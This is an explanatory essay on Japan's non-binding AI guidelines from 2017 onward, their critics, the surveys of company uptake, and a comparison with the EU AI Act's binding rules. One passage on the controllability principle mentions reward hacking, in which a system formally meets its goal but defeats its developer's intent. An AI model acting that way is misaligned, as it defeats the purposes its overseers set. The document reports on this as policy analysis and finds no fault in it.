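# Japan's voluntary AI guidelines: the case for soft law, its critics and the turn toward legislation

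## The 2017 guidelines and how they were meant to work

Japan's voluntary AI guidelines are government-backed documents on how companies should develop and use artificial intelligence. No one is legally required to follow them. The first was a July 2017 draft for AI developers, and Japan relied mainly on such guidelines until parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. That law contains no penalties, but a November 2026 outline proposes amending it to add duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI. The European Union adopted binding rules in 2024. The panel that wrote the 2017 draft had to judge what voluntary rules could achieve, and where they would stop working, before anyone had experience with them.

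Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning written norms, such as guidelines and principles, that aim to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce as such. For example, a health ministry's dietary guidelines recommend a limit on salt, but nobody is fined for exceeding it. Hard law is binding and usually backed by orders, fines or liability. A speed limit is hard law because the police can fine a driver who breaks it.

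The 2017 draft came from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications and broadcasting in Japan. In October 2016 MIC set up the Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference), an expert panel that could advise but not make rules. The Conference's overview of its draft report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017), lists members including executives from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google, professors of law, economics and computer science, and the head of a group concerned with technology for older people. The panel's main worry, reflected in the word "network" in its name, was that once AI systems connect to the internet and to one another, a fault in one can spread at once to others, including those abroad.

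### From Takamatsu to the July 2017 draft

Press reports made the idea sound stricter. On 15 April 2016 The Japan Times (2016) reported that the government would propose "basic rules" for AI research to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. A day later, *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo in the Thai newspaper The Nation, said that developers "will have to comply" with the rules, though it also called the principles guidelines. Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and later prime minister, presented eight principles to her G7 colleagues in Takamatsu on 29 April. According to The Japan Times (2016), she said that the other ministers generally supported her call for further discussion, which falls short of agreeing to the principles.

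Her one-page handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, describes a framework for developers to take into account. It names as models the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which have no legal force. The handout does not contain the word "non-binding", but two years later a ministry official, Tsuchiya (2018), described the Takamatsu proposal as "non-regulatory and non-binding" in *Towards AI Network Society*. Tsuchiya was writing in hindsight, but the choice of models also suggests that the proposal was meant to be non-binding, and the newspapers probably overstated what Japan was asking for.

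How much *indirect* pressure to put behind the principles was still undecided at the end of 2016. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点* (2016), an issues paper that its secretariat released for comment on 28 December, offered several ideas for making the principles effective. Governments could write the principles into the conditions for public procurement and research grants. An independent body could certify AI systems that conformed, using information that developers volunteered. A user who had relied on the certificate could then face less liability if the system harmed a third party. Lighter liability would give buyers a reason to prefer certified systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to seek the certificate. Rather than leave everything to the market, the secretariat suggested that governments consider separate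 arrangements for sectors where interests such as human rights were at stake.

MIC dropped the certification scheme after a comment period that ran to the end of January 2017. One objection was that the scheme would make developers timid and hold AI back. In its replies to the comments, *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, MIC explained that readers might mistake the item for an official scheme with compulsory certification. The Conference toward AI Network Society's full draft report, *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), describes a wider change after the same comments, under which the guidelines would set no standards that developers must obey. In March 2017 MIC held a forum at the University of Tokyo with officials from the United States, Europe and the OECD, and representatives from companies and research. According to the Conference, the participants broadly agreed that a "non-regulatory and non-binding"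 approach was right.

So the proposal was probably never legally binding. Between December and July, the drafters removed the mechanisms that might have put anyone who ignored it at a disadvantage.

### The text

MIC published the result on 28 July 2017, as MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) records, under the title Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions. In Tsuchiya's English summary there are nine principles. Slightly shortened, they come to this:

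1. Collaboration: pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.
2. Transparency: pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments.
3. Controllability: pay attention to whether people can control the system.
4. Safety: take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through actuators (moving parts such as a robot's arm) or other devices.
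5. Security: pay attention to the system's security.
6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. User assistance: take care that the system supports users and gives them suitable choices.
9. Accountability: make efforts to be accountable to users and other stakeholders.

Collaboration was the only new principle. The other eight dated from Takamatsu, but their wording had since become weaker. The April 2016 handout included "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", whereas by July 2017 developers only had to pay attention to controllability.

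The explanatory notes are more technical than the short principles they accompany, and they raise specific concerns that were rather advanced for 2017. For controllability, the Conference recommended testing a system in a laboratory or other closed environment before release. It also wanted developers to consider whether humans, or other AI systems they trust, could effectively monitor the system and could stop, disconnect or repair it. A footnote mentions reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal but defeats what its developer intended.

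The guidelines address every developer of AI systems that can connect to a network, including companies that offer services built on their own AI. They do not cover work inside a closed laboratory or a secure sandbox (an isolated test environment). "AI" means software that changes its own outputs or programs during use, by learning or similar means, and any system containing such software. The Conference justified including all developers on the grounds that the guidelines are not binding.

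The document is voluntary and is only a draft. The Conference wrote it as a starting point for guidelines that the G7 and the OECD might later adopt.

Two Japanese versions from the summer of 2017 show how much care went into describing that status. Neither cover gives a month or day, but the earlier version, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), accompanied the draft report that went out for comment from 14 June to 7 July, so it dates from mid-June at the latest. In it the Conference called the guidelines "non-binding" soft law. The revised version, the Conference toward AI Network Society's identically titled *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), contains wording that members requested at a meeting on 20 July. In its preface and statement of purpose, the Conference expanded the phrase to "non-regulatory and non-binding".

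MIC gave no reason for the extra word in its draft replies to the summer's comments, *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. It most likely added the word to reassure people, since several commenters were worried about limits on research and the phrase had been in circulation since the March forum. The word changed little in substance because the June preface had already ruled out regulation as an aim.

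### The theory of change

The Conference never fully explained in one place how a non-binding document would make AI safer, but most of the steps in its reasoning are in the preface, the statement of purpose and the annex. The steps follow in order, with a note on what the Conference stated and what it left implicit.

1. AI services cross borders over networks, so one country's rules reach only part of the problem. The Conference stated the first half and concluded that countries need shared guidelines. It left the weakness of national rules for the reader to infer.
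2. The technology is still changing, so fixed duties could burden research or favour one technique over another. The Conference stated this plainly. It rejected regulation as an aim for that reason, and promised to avoid excessive burdens on developers and to keep revising the text.
3. Developers, service providers, users, governments and international bodies discuss the matter openly and reach a consensus. This is explicit too, though there is no procedure for the case where they fail to agree.
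4. The participants share best practice, and standards bodies publish recommended models. The Conference stated both. It left implicit that this is how a phrase like "pay attention to controllability" becomes something an engineer can act on.
5. Developers adopt the practices. The Conference expected this of them and said little about why they would do it.
6. The benefits of AI grow and its risks shrink. This is the declared purpose of the guidelines, and it depends on developers actually having changed what they do.

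The guidelines' main weakness is that developers have little reason to adopt them. Testing a system before release, building in a way to stop it and answering users' questions all cost money, and a competitor who skips them saves that money. The closest thing to an incentive is public trust. In the revised preface, the Conference toward AI Network Society added that it hoped sharing best practices would win the confidence of users and society and so make it easier to introduce AI. Its 2018 report added that public anxiety might itself hold AI back, so guidance should relieve that anxiety and build trust.

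That is a real reason for an industry to want good conduct, but a weaker one for a single company, which bears the full burden of its own care while sharing the public's trust with every careless rival. The incentive applies to individual companies only if customers can tell careful developers from careless ones, which the deleted certification scheme was meant to help them do. The accountability principle partly serves the same purpose, since it says developers should explain their systems to users. But nobody checks the explanations, and a developer who gives none breaks no rule. None of the December ideas (procurement, grants, certification, lighter liability) appears in the July text or in its annex on the roles of governments and other parties.

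### One principle in practice

The transparency principle covers systems that may affect people's lives, bodies, freedom, privacy or property. One example is a system that helps banks decide on loans, and lending was among the scenarios the Conference studied. The developer of such a system should consider whether someone can check which data about an applicant went in and which decision came out, and whether someone can explain why the system recommended a refusal.

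Developers are expected to follow the principle only as far as is reasonable given the technology and its use. They need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and the Conference wanted the principle interpreted with due regard for trade secrets. The secretariat had gone further in the December issues paper, proposing that developers *should ensure* that inputs and outputs are verifiable for systems with serious effects on individuals. It suggested a best-efforts standard only for the reasoning in between, because deep learning can make that reasoning opaque.

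One commenter asked whether a deep-learning system is transparent as long as the researchers understand what they put in and how they trained it. MIC answered that the developer must be able to verify inputs and outputs and explain results, and must also be ready to account for them to users in good time. For the loan system, the researchers' own understanding would therefore not be enough, because the bank would also have to be able to get an explanation.

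A developer that ignores the guidelines faces no inspection or fine under them. They also create no complaints office and no certificate that the developer could lose. A bank that notices may buy from another developer, and ordinary law on matters such as personal data still applies. A rejected applicant, who is not the developer's customer and may not know that the system exists, benefits from the principle only if the developer chooses to follow it.

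### Objections from both sides

Most early critics thought the guidelines were too strong. Researchers asked MIC to exempt advanced research, or to permit experiments on live networks where the number of test users was small. One commenter asked whether a laboratory could set aside the privacy, user-assistance and accountability principles if its test subjects consented. These requests suggest that the people making them read the draft as binding rules rather than advice. MIC replied that the guidelines did not restrict research, and that a developer who explains the experiment and obtains consent is already heeding the principles as far as those subjects are concerned. It had given a similar answer earlier in the year to the complaint that nobody can be sure of stopping an AI system safely, saying that developers should do what the technology allows and be open about the limits.

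The argument was sharpest on 20 July 2017, eight days before publication. The minutes, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会 議事概要* (2017), record a dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle any kind of task. The draft's definition of AI could include it. IBM Japan's representative, Yamamoto, objected that AGI did not exist and that nobody could foresee how other countries would treat the text. Yamamoto argued that even a non-binding document could limit research in practice once developers began complying with it.

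Other members answered in different ways:

- Koichi Hori, an engineering professor and the subcommittee's technical adviser, said that the point of the text was to let researchers go ahead with confidence.
- The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya turned the objection round. If AGI was so remote, including it could hamper nobody now, and since its behaviour would be harder to predict than that of narrow systems, it was the last thing to leave out.
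- Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer, thought that silence would be worse for researchers, because company lawyers and university ethics committees with nothing to go by might simply assume that AGI was dangerous and clamp down.
- Noriko Kondo, from the group concerned with technology for older people, found the principles to be common sense and warned that developers who refused to endorse them would alarm users.

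Yamamoto did not get AGI removed, but the revised text records the minority view. It also calls further discussion of the definition "necessary", where the draft had called it only something to hope for.

The fear of regulation by the back door looks exaggerated judging by the July text, which contains little that could be enforced. It looks more reasonable in light of the December paper, in which the secretariat had contemplated tying public contracts and research money to the principles. A government that sets such conditions can make a voluntary standard costly to ignore without changing its text.

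Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, criticized the broad definition on different grounds in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion it sent to another government council that May. The company pointed out that software that changes its output in use includes most web services, as well as the ordinary program that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters and reorders its suggestions according to past choices. It argued that principles covering so much should be presented as principles for information systems in general. The criticism is fair, and it shows a drawback of soft law. Because the text bound nobody, the Conference could cover nearly everything and had less need to work out which systems were actually dangerous.

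Some critics preferred hard law. A comment on the Conference's 2018 report argued that companies cannot predict ad hoc soft law and will therefore invest less, and that any state regulation of AI should be by statute, with proper conditions and precise definitions. MIC replied that AI was in its infancy and that early legislation could stunt it, so it was better to build consensus through shared practice and non-binding guidance. This argument depends on AI being at an early stage and would weaken as the technology matured. In December 2016 the secretariat had taken a similar view on one narrow topic, the links between AI systems, where it thought legal regulation premature at least until harm became clearly probable.

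That leaves the opposite worry, that principles without enforcement change nothing. The secretariat looked for ways to make them effective, which suggests that it saw the problem early. In 2021 a member of the public, commenting on later guidelines from the economy ministry, METI, asked what a company gains by following a text with no legal force and what it loses by not following it. Without an answer, the commenter feared, nobody would consult the guidelines. METI repeated in its published reply, *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022), that binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate for the time being, and added that managing AI's risks was important for realising its benefits. Both points may well be true, but neither gives a company a reason to spend money on precautions that its competitors skip.

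## What became of the guidelines, and whether companies followed them

The Conference hoped that governments would agree on shared principles and that developers would then put them into practice. Governments agreed on principles within two years, but nobody seems to have measured whether developers changed what they do.

### The OECD and the G7

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted principles based on them a month later. In 2023 Japan held the G7 presidency and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which by the end of the year had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. All of these texts are voluntary, and many ideas from the 2017 guidelines reappear in them.

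| Idea | 2017 guidelines | OECD AI Principles | Hiroshima code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments | People can understand an outcome and challenge it | Developers publish their systems' capabilities and limits |
| Safety | Developers test in a closed environment before release | Organisations manage risk throughout a system's life | Developers test before and after release, also with outside testers |
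| Human control | Humans can monitor, stop or repair the system | Safeguards leave room for human decisions | No separate item |
| Privacy | A principle of its own | One of several values to respect | Safeguards for personal data |
| Accountability | Developers make efforts to be accountable to users | Organisations answer for the proper functioning of their systems | Developers disclose their governance and risk policies |
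| Links between AI systems | A principle of its own | No separate item | No separate item |

The overlap is large but is weak evidence of influence, because most of these ideas were already circulating. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 meeting of researchers in California, also covered safety, transparency, privacy and human control. Neither later text has an equivalent of the principle on links between AI systems, which was the closest to the Conference's own concerns and would have been the best sign of Japanese influence.

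The documented influence is more modest. Japan raised the subject at the G7 in 2016, before most governments had a position on it. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* (2022) credits the panel's guidelines with contributing to discussions at the OECD, G7 and G20, but that is the Conference's own account. The Conference's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021) notes that a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes responsible AI, picked the 2017 draft as one of 30 promising initiatives. But the group did so in late 2020, after the OECD had adopted its principles.

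Japan clearly played a part in the Hiroshima AI Process, since it chaired the G7 that year. Its involvement shows that the government stuck to its approach, but not that the negotiators worked from the 2017 text. Japan probably deserves credit for putting AI principles on the agenda early, but there is no comparable evidence that it supplied their content.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

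Unlike the 2017 guidelines, the Hiroshima code has a public record of which organisations say they follow it. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring voluntary adoption, and reporting opened in February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Organisations fill in a questionnaire about, among other things, how they identify risks, secure information, govern their AI work and help people recognise AI-generated content (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages yearly updates. In May 2026, it introduced a simpler version with different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI (OECD, 2026).

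By 19 November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, 11 of them Japanese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice. Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and all the Chinese developers were missing. The total overstates the coverage of advanced AI, since the organisations include a Korean preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator.

When the OECD launched the new version, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those that had not yet reported under it. They still can, because the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

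The reports contain useful information. An OECD press release, reposted as EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risk, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Outsiders can compare what companies say and later hold a company to its published answers. But the OECD does not verify submissions, and it states that being listed does not certify compliance with the code. Readers also cannot tell whether a company adopted a practice because of the code or would have done so anyway.

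### The Conference reviews its own work

At home, the Conference followed the 2017 text with the AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019, which cover those who provide or use AI services. These are more practical in places. On when a human should step into an AI system's decision, for example, the Conference offered five criteria:

- which rights and interests of the person affected are at stake
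- how reliable the AI is compared with a human
- how much time there is to decide
- whether the user is able to judge the matter
- how much protection the subject of the decision needs

These criteria would mostly favour human review for the bank loan, since a refusal matters a great deal to the applicant and a bank can usually take its time.

The Conference toward AI Network Society also invited companies to describe what they were doing. Its 2021 overview lists 23 presentations, most of them by companies, including Google, IBM Japan, NEC, Sony and Toshiba. According to the overview, many developers and service providers had drawn on the Conference's guidelines, along with other principles, when they wrote their own. This is the best evidence that the 2017 text reached companies at all, but the sample is favourable because the Conference was looking for businesses making "advanced or ambitious"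 efforts and the companies were describing themselves.

In a more thorough review in 2022, the Conference toward AI Network Society compared its two sets of guidelines with 67 foreign texts and 22 Japanese ones. It found some values that its own lists lacked, such as traceability and "monitoring, auditing". It also found that its guidelines had mainly used "accountability" to mean a duty to explain, whereas some foreign texts included a duty to respond and provide relief when something goes wrong.

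Then it looked at cases where AI had caused problems, in areas such as hiring, medicine and crime prediction. It concluded that in many of them, its own existing principles already covered the values that should have been respected. "The problem is one of effectiveness", it wrote, meaning how to put the principles into practice. This suggests that better wording would not have prevented those incidents.

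One participant thought the 2017 text had served its purpose and needed a new title, structure and content. The panel raised the possibility of merging its two guidelines and of making them more effective with check sheets or certification. MIC had dropped its own certification scheme five years earlier. By the time of the panel's discussion, an industry association, the Japan Cloud Industry Association (ASPIC), had started certifying that AI cloud services disclose information about their safety and reliability. In 2026 it added a scheme for services with generative AI built in (日本時事新聞, *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化*, 2026). These certificates give buyers some of the information they lacked under the 2017 approach. But because they cover only what providers disclose, a certified service may still not be very safe.

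### One set of guidelines for business

In April 2024 the two ministries merged the Conference's two texts with METI's governance guidelines to form the AI Guidelines for Business, which sort the advice by role, for AI developers, AI providers and business users. The current edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), still describes them as "non-binding soft law". The ministries warn, however, that a company may lose business opportunities if society finds its efforts inadequate.

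Version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, added definitions, risks and precautions for AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and for physical AI, such as robots. Seven months later MIC's governance panel, which works under the Conference, began another revision. According to 日本時事新聞, officials conceded that the advice on agents was basic and poorly organised, and proposed a table setting out who should do what. To keep an agent's access rights to a minimum, for example, the developer would restrict the data the model draws on, the provider would limit the tools the agent can use, and the business user would check regularly that the agent had not exceeded its permissions.

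That is much more concrete than "pay attention to controllability", and a customer or an auditor could check it. The ministries plan to publish the update in late March 2027. Four versions in two years also support the Conference's argument that soft law is easy to revise. But the process is less open than the 2017 theory called for. A working group is reviewing the guidelines' list of AI risks, and the secretariat kept its papers for all three of the group's meetings private, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

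### How many companies use them

MIC has published two surveys of companies' use of the guidelines. Eighty companies in three trade associations answered the survey of 2 to 18 October 2024. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (2025) reports that 79% of them knew the guidelines and 40% had used them in their work. Only 9% had used the accompanying checklist or worksheet, the part closest to an audit.

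A year later, between 15 October and 7 November 2025, MIC collected 120 replies from 112 companies in five associations. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026) puts awareness at 81% and use at 46%, and 35% said they shared or used the guidelines across the whole company. The rise in use may not be real, because MIC had added two associations, one of them devoted to AI governance, whose members are probably more interested in the subject than most.

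Both samples are small and probably make the guidelines look more widely used than they are. 総務省 (MIC)'s *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) explains that, for the first survey, the ministry chose from associations with which it already had a relationship. "Use" is also a broad category that includes circulating the guidelines as reading or mentioning them in a training course, as well as writing company rules based on them. In October 2026 the ministries began a wider survey that includes 32 industry bodies and local governments, which should give a better picture.

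The 2025 answers also suggest which principles companies care about. Respondents could pick up to five priorities, and 67 chose security, 59 disinformation and 48 privacy. Only 17 chose keeping AI decisions verifiable, and six chose explaining how they follow the guidelines. A security breach hurts the company, and the law protects privacy. A company has less to lose when it fails to explain a decision to an outsider such as the rejected loan applicant. The ranking fits the worry that voluntary rules work best where companies already have other reasons to act, though a low ranking does not prove that companies neglect a principle.

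MIC asked whether companies knew and used the guidelines, but the published results do not show how many follow them or audit their work against them. Compliance would be difficult to measure with the current text. Some companies told MIC that they could not judge whether a specific case conformed to the guidelines, and one had tried to read them and given up.

Even company rules based on the guidelines may go unchecked. GameBusiness.jp's *AI利用ルール「運用済み」は管理層の35％、ルールがあっても半数近くは「守られているか確かめられない」* (November 2026) reported a survey of 328 desk workers about their employers' AI rules. Among managers, 35% said such rules were in operation. Where rules existed, nearly half of respondents could not check whether people followed them.

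### Whether companies comply without sanctions

A defender of soft law can reply that Japanese companies do not need the threat of a fine to comply, because they deal with the ministries constantly, care about their reputations, and have customers who expect them to follow official guidance.

There is some evidence for this. The panel revising the guidelines includes staff from Fujitsu, SoftBank and NEC, so these companies know what officials expect and help to decide what is realistic. LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo! Japan, told the panel that it consults the guidelines when turning its general AI policy into company rules. Customers also apply pressure. In the 2024 survey, an IT supplier complained to MIC that several clients had asked it to comply with the guidelines, apparently thinking that a "guideline" must be followed to the letter. This worried the supplier,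 but such pressure would make a voluntary text effective.

The government can add to the pressure to follow guidelines without passing a law. Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, give the example of guidelines on data contracts in farming. When farmers buy smart equipment with government subsidies, their service contracts must comply with those guidelines. In 2016, MIC's secretariat floated the similar idea of attaching conditions to public money.

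Seminar slides by the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026), describe a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property that relies on reputation to influence companies. The code has no penalties, but the Cabinet Office would publish a list of the companies that accept it. Those companies would have to follow each principle or explain why not, and having no system in place would not count as a sufficient explanation.

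The argument that customers and public money lead companies to follow the guidelines is fairly convincing, because companies could lose either. The argument that close ties to government do the same is weaker, because only 40% of the companies in MIC's 2024 sample had used the guidelines, even though MIC drew the sample from associations with ties to it. Some of the other companies may behave well without consulting the guidelines, but nobody has shown that they do.

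Foreign companies are a harder test of voluntary guidelines. Google and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary both have staff on MIC's panel, so a better example is a developer with no office in Japan that releases a model for anyone to download. It has no relationship with a ministry to protect and no Japanese subsidy to lose. A Japanese company that builds a service on the model may face questions from its own customers, and it can choose another model, but it has no supply contract that would let it demand more careful testing from the developer. Bad publicity in Japan would matter to the developer only if it cared about the Japanese market.

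Large Japanese companies can insist on terms when they buy directly from a foreign developer. Other developers may act responsibly for reasons unrelated to Japan, and absence from the OECD's list is not evidence of carelessness. Still, the pressures that might make voluntary guidelines work in Japan are mostly domestic and, like national rules, have limited reach over AI from abroad.

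## The EU's binding law compared with Japan's approach

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a binding law on AI. In *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*, dated 9 July 2021, an expert group at Japan's economy ministry (METI) judged binding rules for AI across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment".

### Why METI's experts preferred guidelines

Like the Conference in 2017, the group worried that detailed rules could hinder innovation, and it added that legislators struggle to keep up with AI. It also said that the same technology can be harmless in one use and worrying in another. People who unlock a phone with face recognition know about it and can switch it off, but they have no such choice about cameras that monitor city streets. A law aimed at face recognition itself would cover both. In fields such as cars and healthcare, the group wanted the existing regulators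 to make the rules, because those regulators had developed their ideas of safety over many years.

For its conclusion, though, the group cited industry opinion and a government handbook that teaches consumers about AI, which is fairly weak support. Most of the industry comments came from a 2020 European Commission consultation. They opposed binding rules for all AI, but many accepted rules for high-risk uses in principle, provided that the Commission defined the scope carefully. The group itself wrote that educating consumers, as the handbook does, would not be enough, because they depend on companies for information. This evidence counts against a law that puts heavy duties on all AI, but the Commission had proposed a narrower law that put most of the duties on high-risk systems.

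### Agile governance

The group's alternative drew on what METI calls agile governance, which another of the ministry's study groups had worked out for digital technology in general. It has four steps:

1. The law sets a goal, such as fair lending, without prescribing how to reach it.
2. Companies choose the means, with help from non-binding guidelines that they write together with officials, users and experts.
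3. Companies explain what they have done, and outside auditors check it where the risk is high enough.
4. Everyone involved reviews the results regularly, and the government revises the rules.

The reasoning behind agile governance is that companies hold most of the information needed to control their own systems. But the study group also wanted penalties large enough to make businesses comply, and rules that require them to disclose information or reward them for doing so.

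For AI, METI's experts kept the flexible parts of this scheme and left out most of the binding ones. The goals came from the government's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are not law, and the means came from voluntary guidelines. The experts acknowledged that incentives might be too weak and, like MIC's secretariat in 2016, suggested using public procurement to strengthen them. They also passed on a warning that people harmed by AI may get no compensation under negligence law when it is unclear who was at fault.

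### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission, it sorts AI systems into four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
- **High risk:** systems for uses such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring must meet strict requirements before they go on sale.
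- **Transparency risk:** companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and label deepfakes.
- **Minimal risk:** most AI systems, such as spam filters, face no new rules.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie many other AI systems. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements, and providers of especially capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most other AI.

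The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same 3% ceiling for general-purpose models. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* applies the lower of the two figures to small and medium-sized firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breached the high-risk rules could therefore be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million.

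Only some of this applies so far. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the position in early December 2026 is as follows:

- The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026.
- Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
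- Transparency rules have applied since August 2026.
- High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and lending will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules for recruitment and lending were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that deadline, postponed them. It also softened a duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

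| | AI Guidelines for Business | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding in every member state |
| Who is covered | Companies and public bodies that develop, provide or use AI in their work | Providers and professional users of AI, including foreign ones whose systems or results reach the EU |
| What triggers a duty | Nothing; companies judge the risk and choose their precautions | The use of the system, or the release of a general-purpose model |
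| Who checks | The company itself, and perhaps its customers | The AI Office and national authorities |
| What a breach costs | No fine, but possibly lost business | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| How fast the text can change | About once a year, by decision of two ministries | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, from proposal to entry into force |

### One case under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer interviews those at the top. The software learned from past hiring decisions, so it may unfairly rank women lower.

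In its guidance on recruitment, the European Commission classes such software as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a main basis for the decision. From December 2027, the software company will have to:

- assess the risks and reduce them
- use good-quality data, to limit discriminatory results
- log the system's activity and keep detailed documentation for the authorities
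- give the employer clear information and make human oversight possible
- make the system accurate, robust and secure
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer will have to follow the instructions for use and put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight. It should also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and that they have a right to an explanation, according to a passage of the law reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

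These protections have two limits. First, the company that makes the ranking software will judge for itself whether it complies, because among the sensitive uses the law lists, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Second, if the company first sells the software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to that version until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. Companies update software often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to release early.

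In Japan, the software company is a developer or provider under the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, and the employer is a business user. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ask the software company to match its precautions to the risk, verify the system and support the employer in running it. They ask the employer to use the software as the provider intended and to try to prevent unexpected disadvantages for applicants. They also ask companies to avoid unfair bias and keep AI decisions verifiable.

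Several Japanese laws apply whether or not the companies follow the guidelines:

- The Act on the Protection of Personal Information prohibits improper use of personal data. METI's experts noted that recent amendments, prompted by concern about profiling, had made it easier for people to have their data deleted or its use stopped.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires employers to give applicants equal opportunities regardless of sex, and another law does the same for disability.
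- The Employment Security Act limits which personal data recruiters may collect and use.

Regulators do use these laws. In 2019 Japan's data protection authority issued a formal recommendation to Recruit Career, which had sold employers scores predicting how likely students were to turn down a job offer.

But the equality laws bind the employer, who may not know how the software ranks people. No law on this list requires the software company to test its product for bias before selling it, or requires anyone to tell applicants that software ranked them. Without that information, a woman the software marked down would struggle to show that the employer had treated her unfairly.

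### How good are the arguments for each?

Defenders of Japan's approach say that existing laws supply the binding rules. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the American research institute NBR, notes that people have sometimes misread the approach as "hands-off". The defence is strongest where a regulator already inspects products, such as cars and medical devices. It is weaker for recruitment software, and there may be gaps even in finance. JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* reports that Japan's financial regulator hinted at the need for new standards on validating AI models and on transparency in AI-driven decisions. Such standards would directly affect the bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

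Japan can also revise its text faster. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while Japan's ministries update their guidelines about once a year. The gap is smaller for amendments, since the EU needed about eight months for its 2026 changes and the ministries expect to need about five for their current revision. But the EU was mostly postponing and simplifying rules, which is probably easier than agreeing on new ones.

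Small firms pay less under the Japanese guidelines. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that complying with the EU AI Act had been more burdensome than expected, and simplified some requirements for smaller companies. But under a binding law, even a careless developer of ranking software has to pay for testing and documentation. This requirement is the EU's best answer to the main weakness of the 2017 guidelines, provided that the authorities check compliance.

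The EU also offers more to people harmed by AI, since a rejected applicant will be able to demand an explanation and complain to an authority. But the EU AI Act gives no right to compensation, so an applicant who wants damages must rely on other laws, as in Japan.

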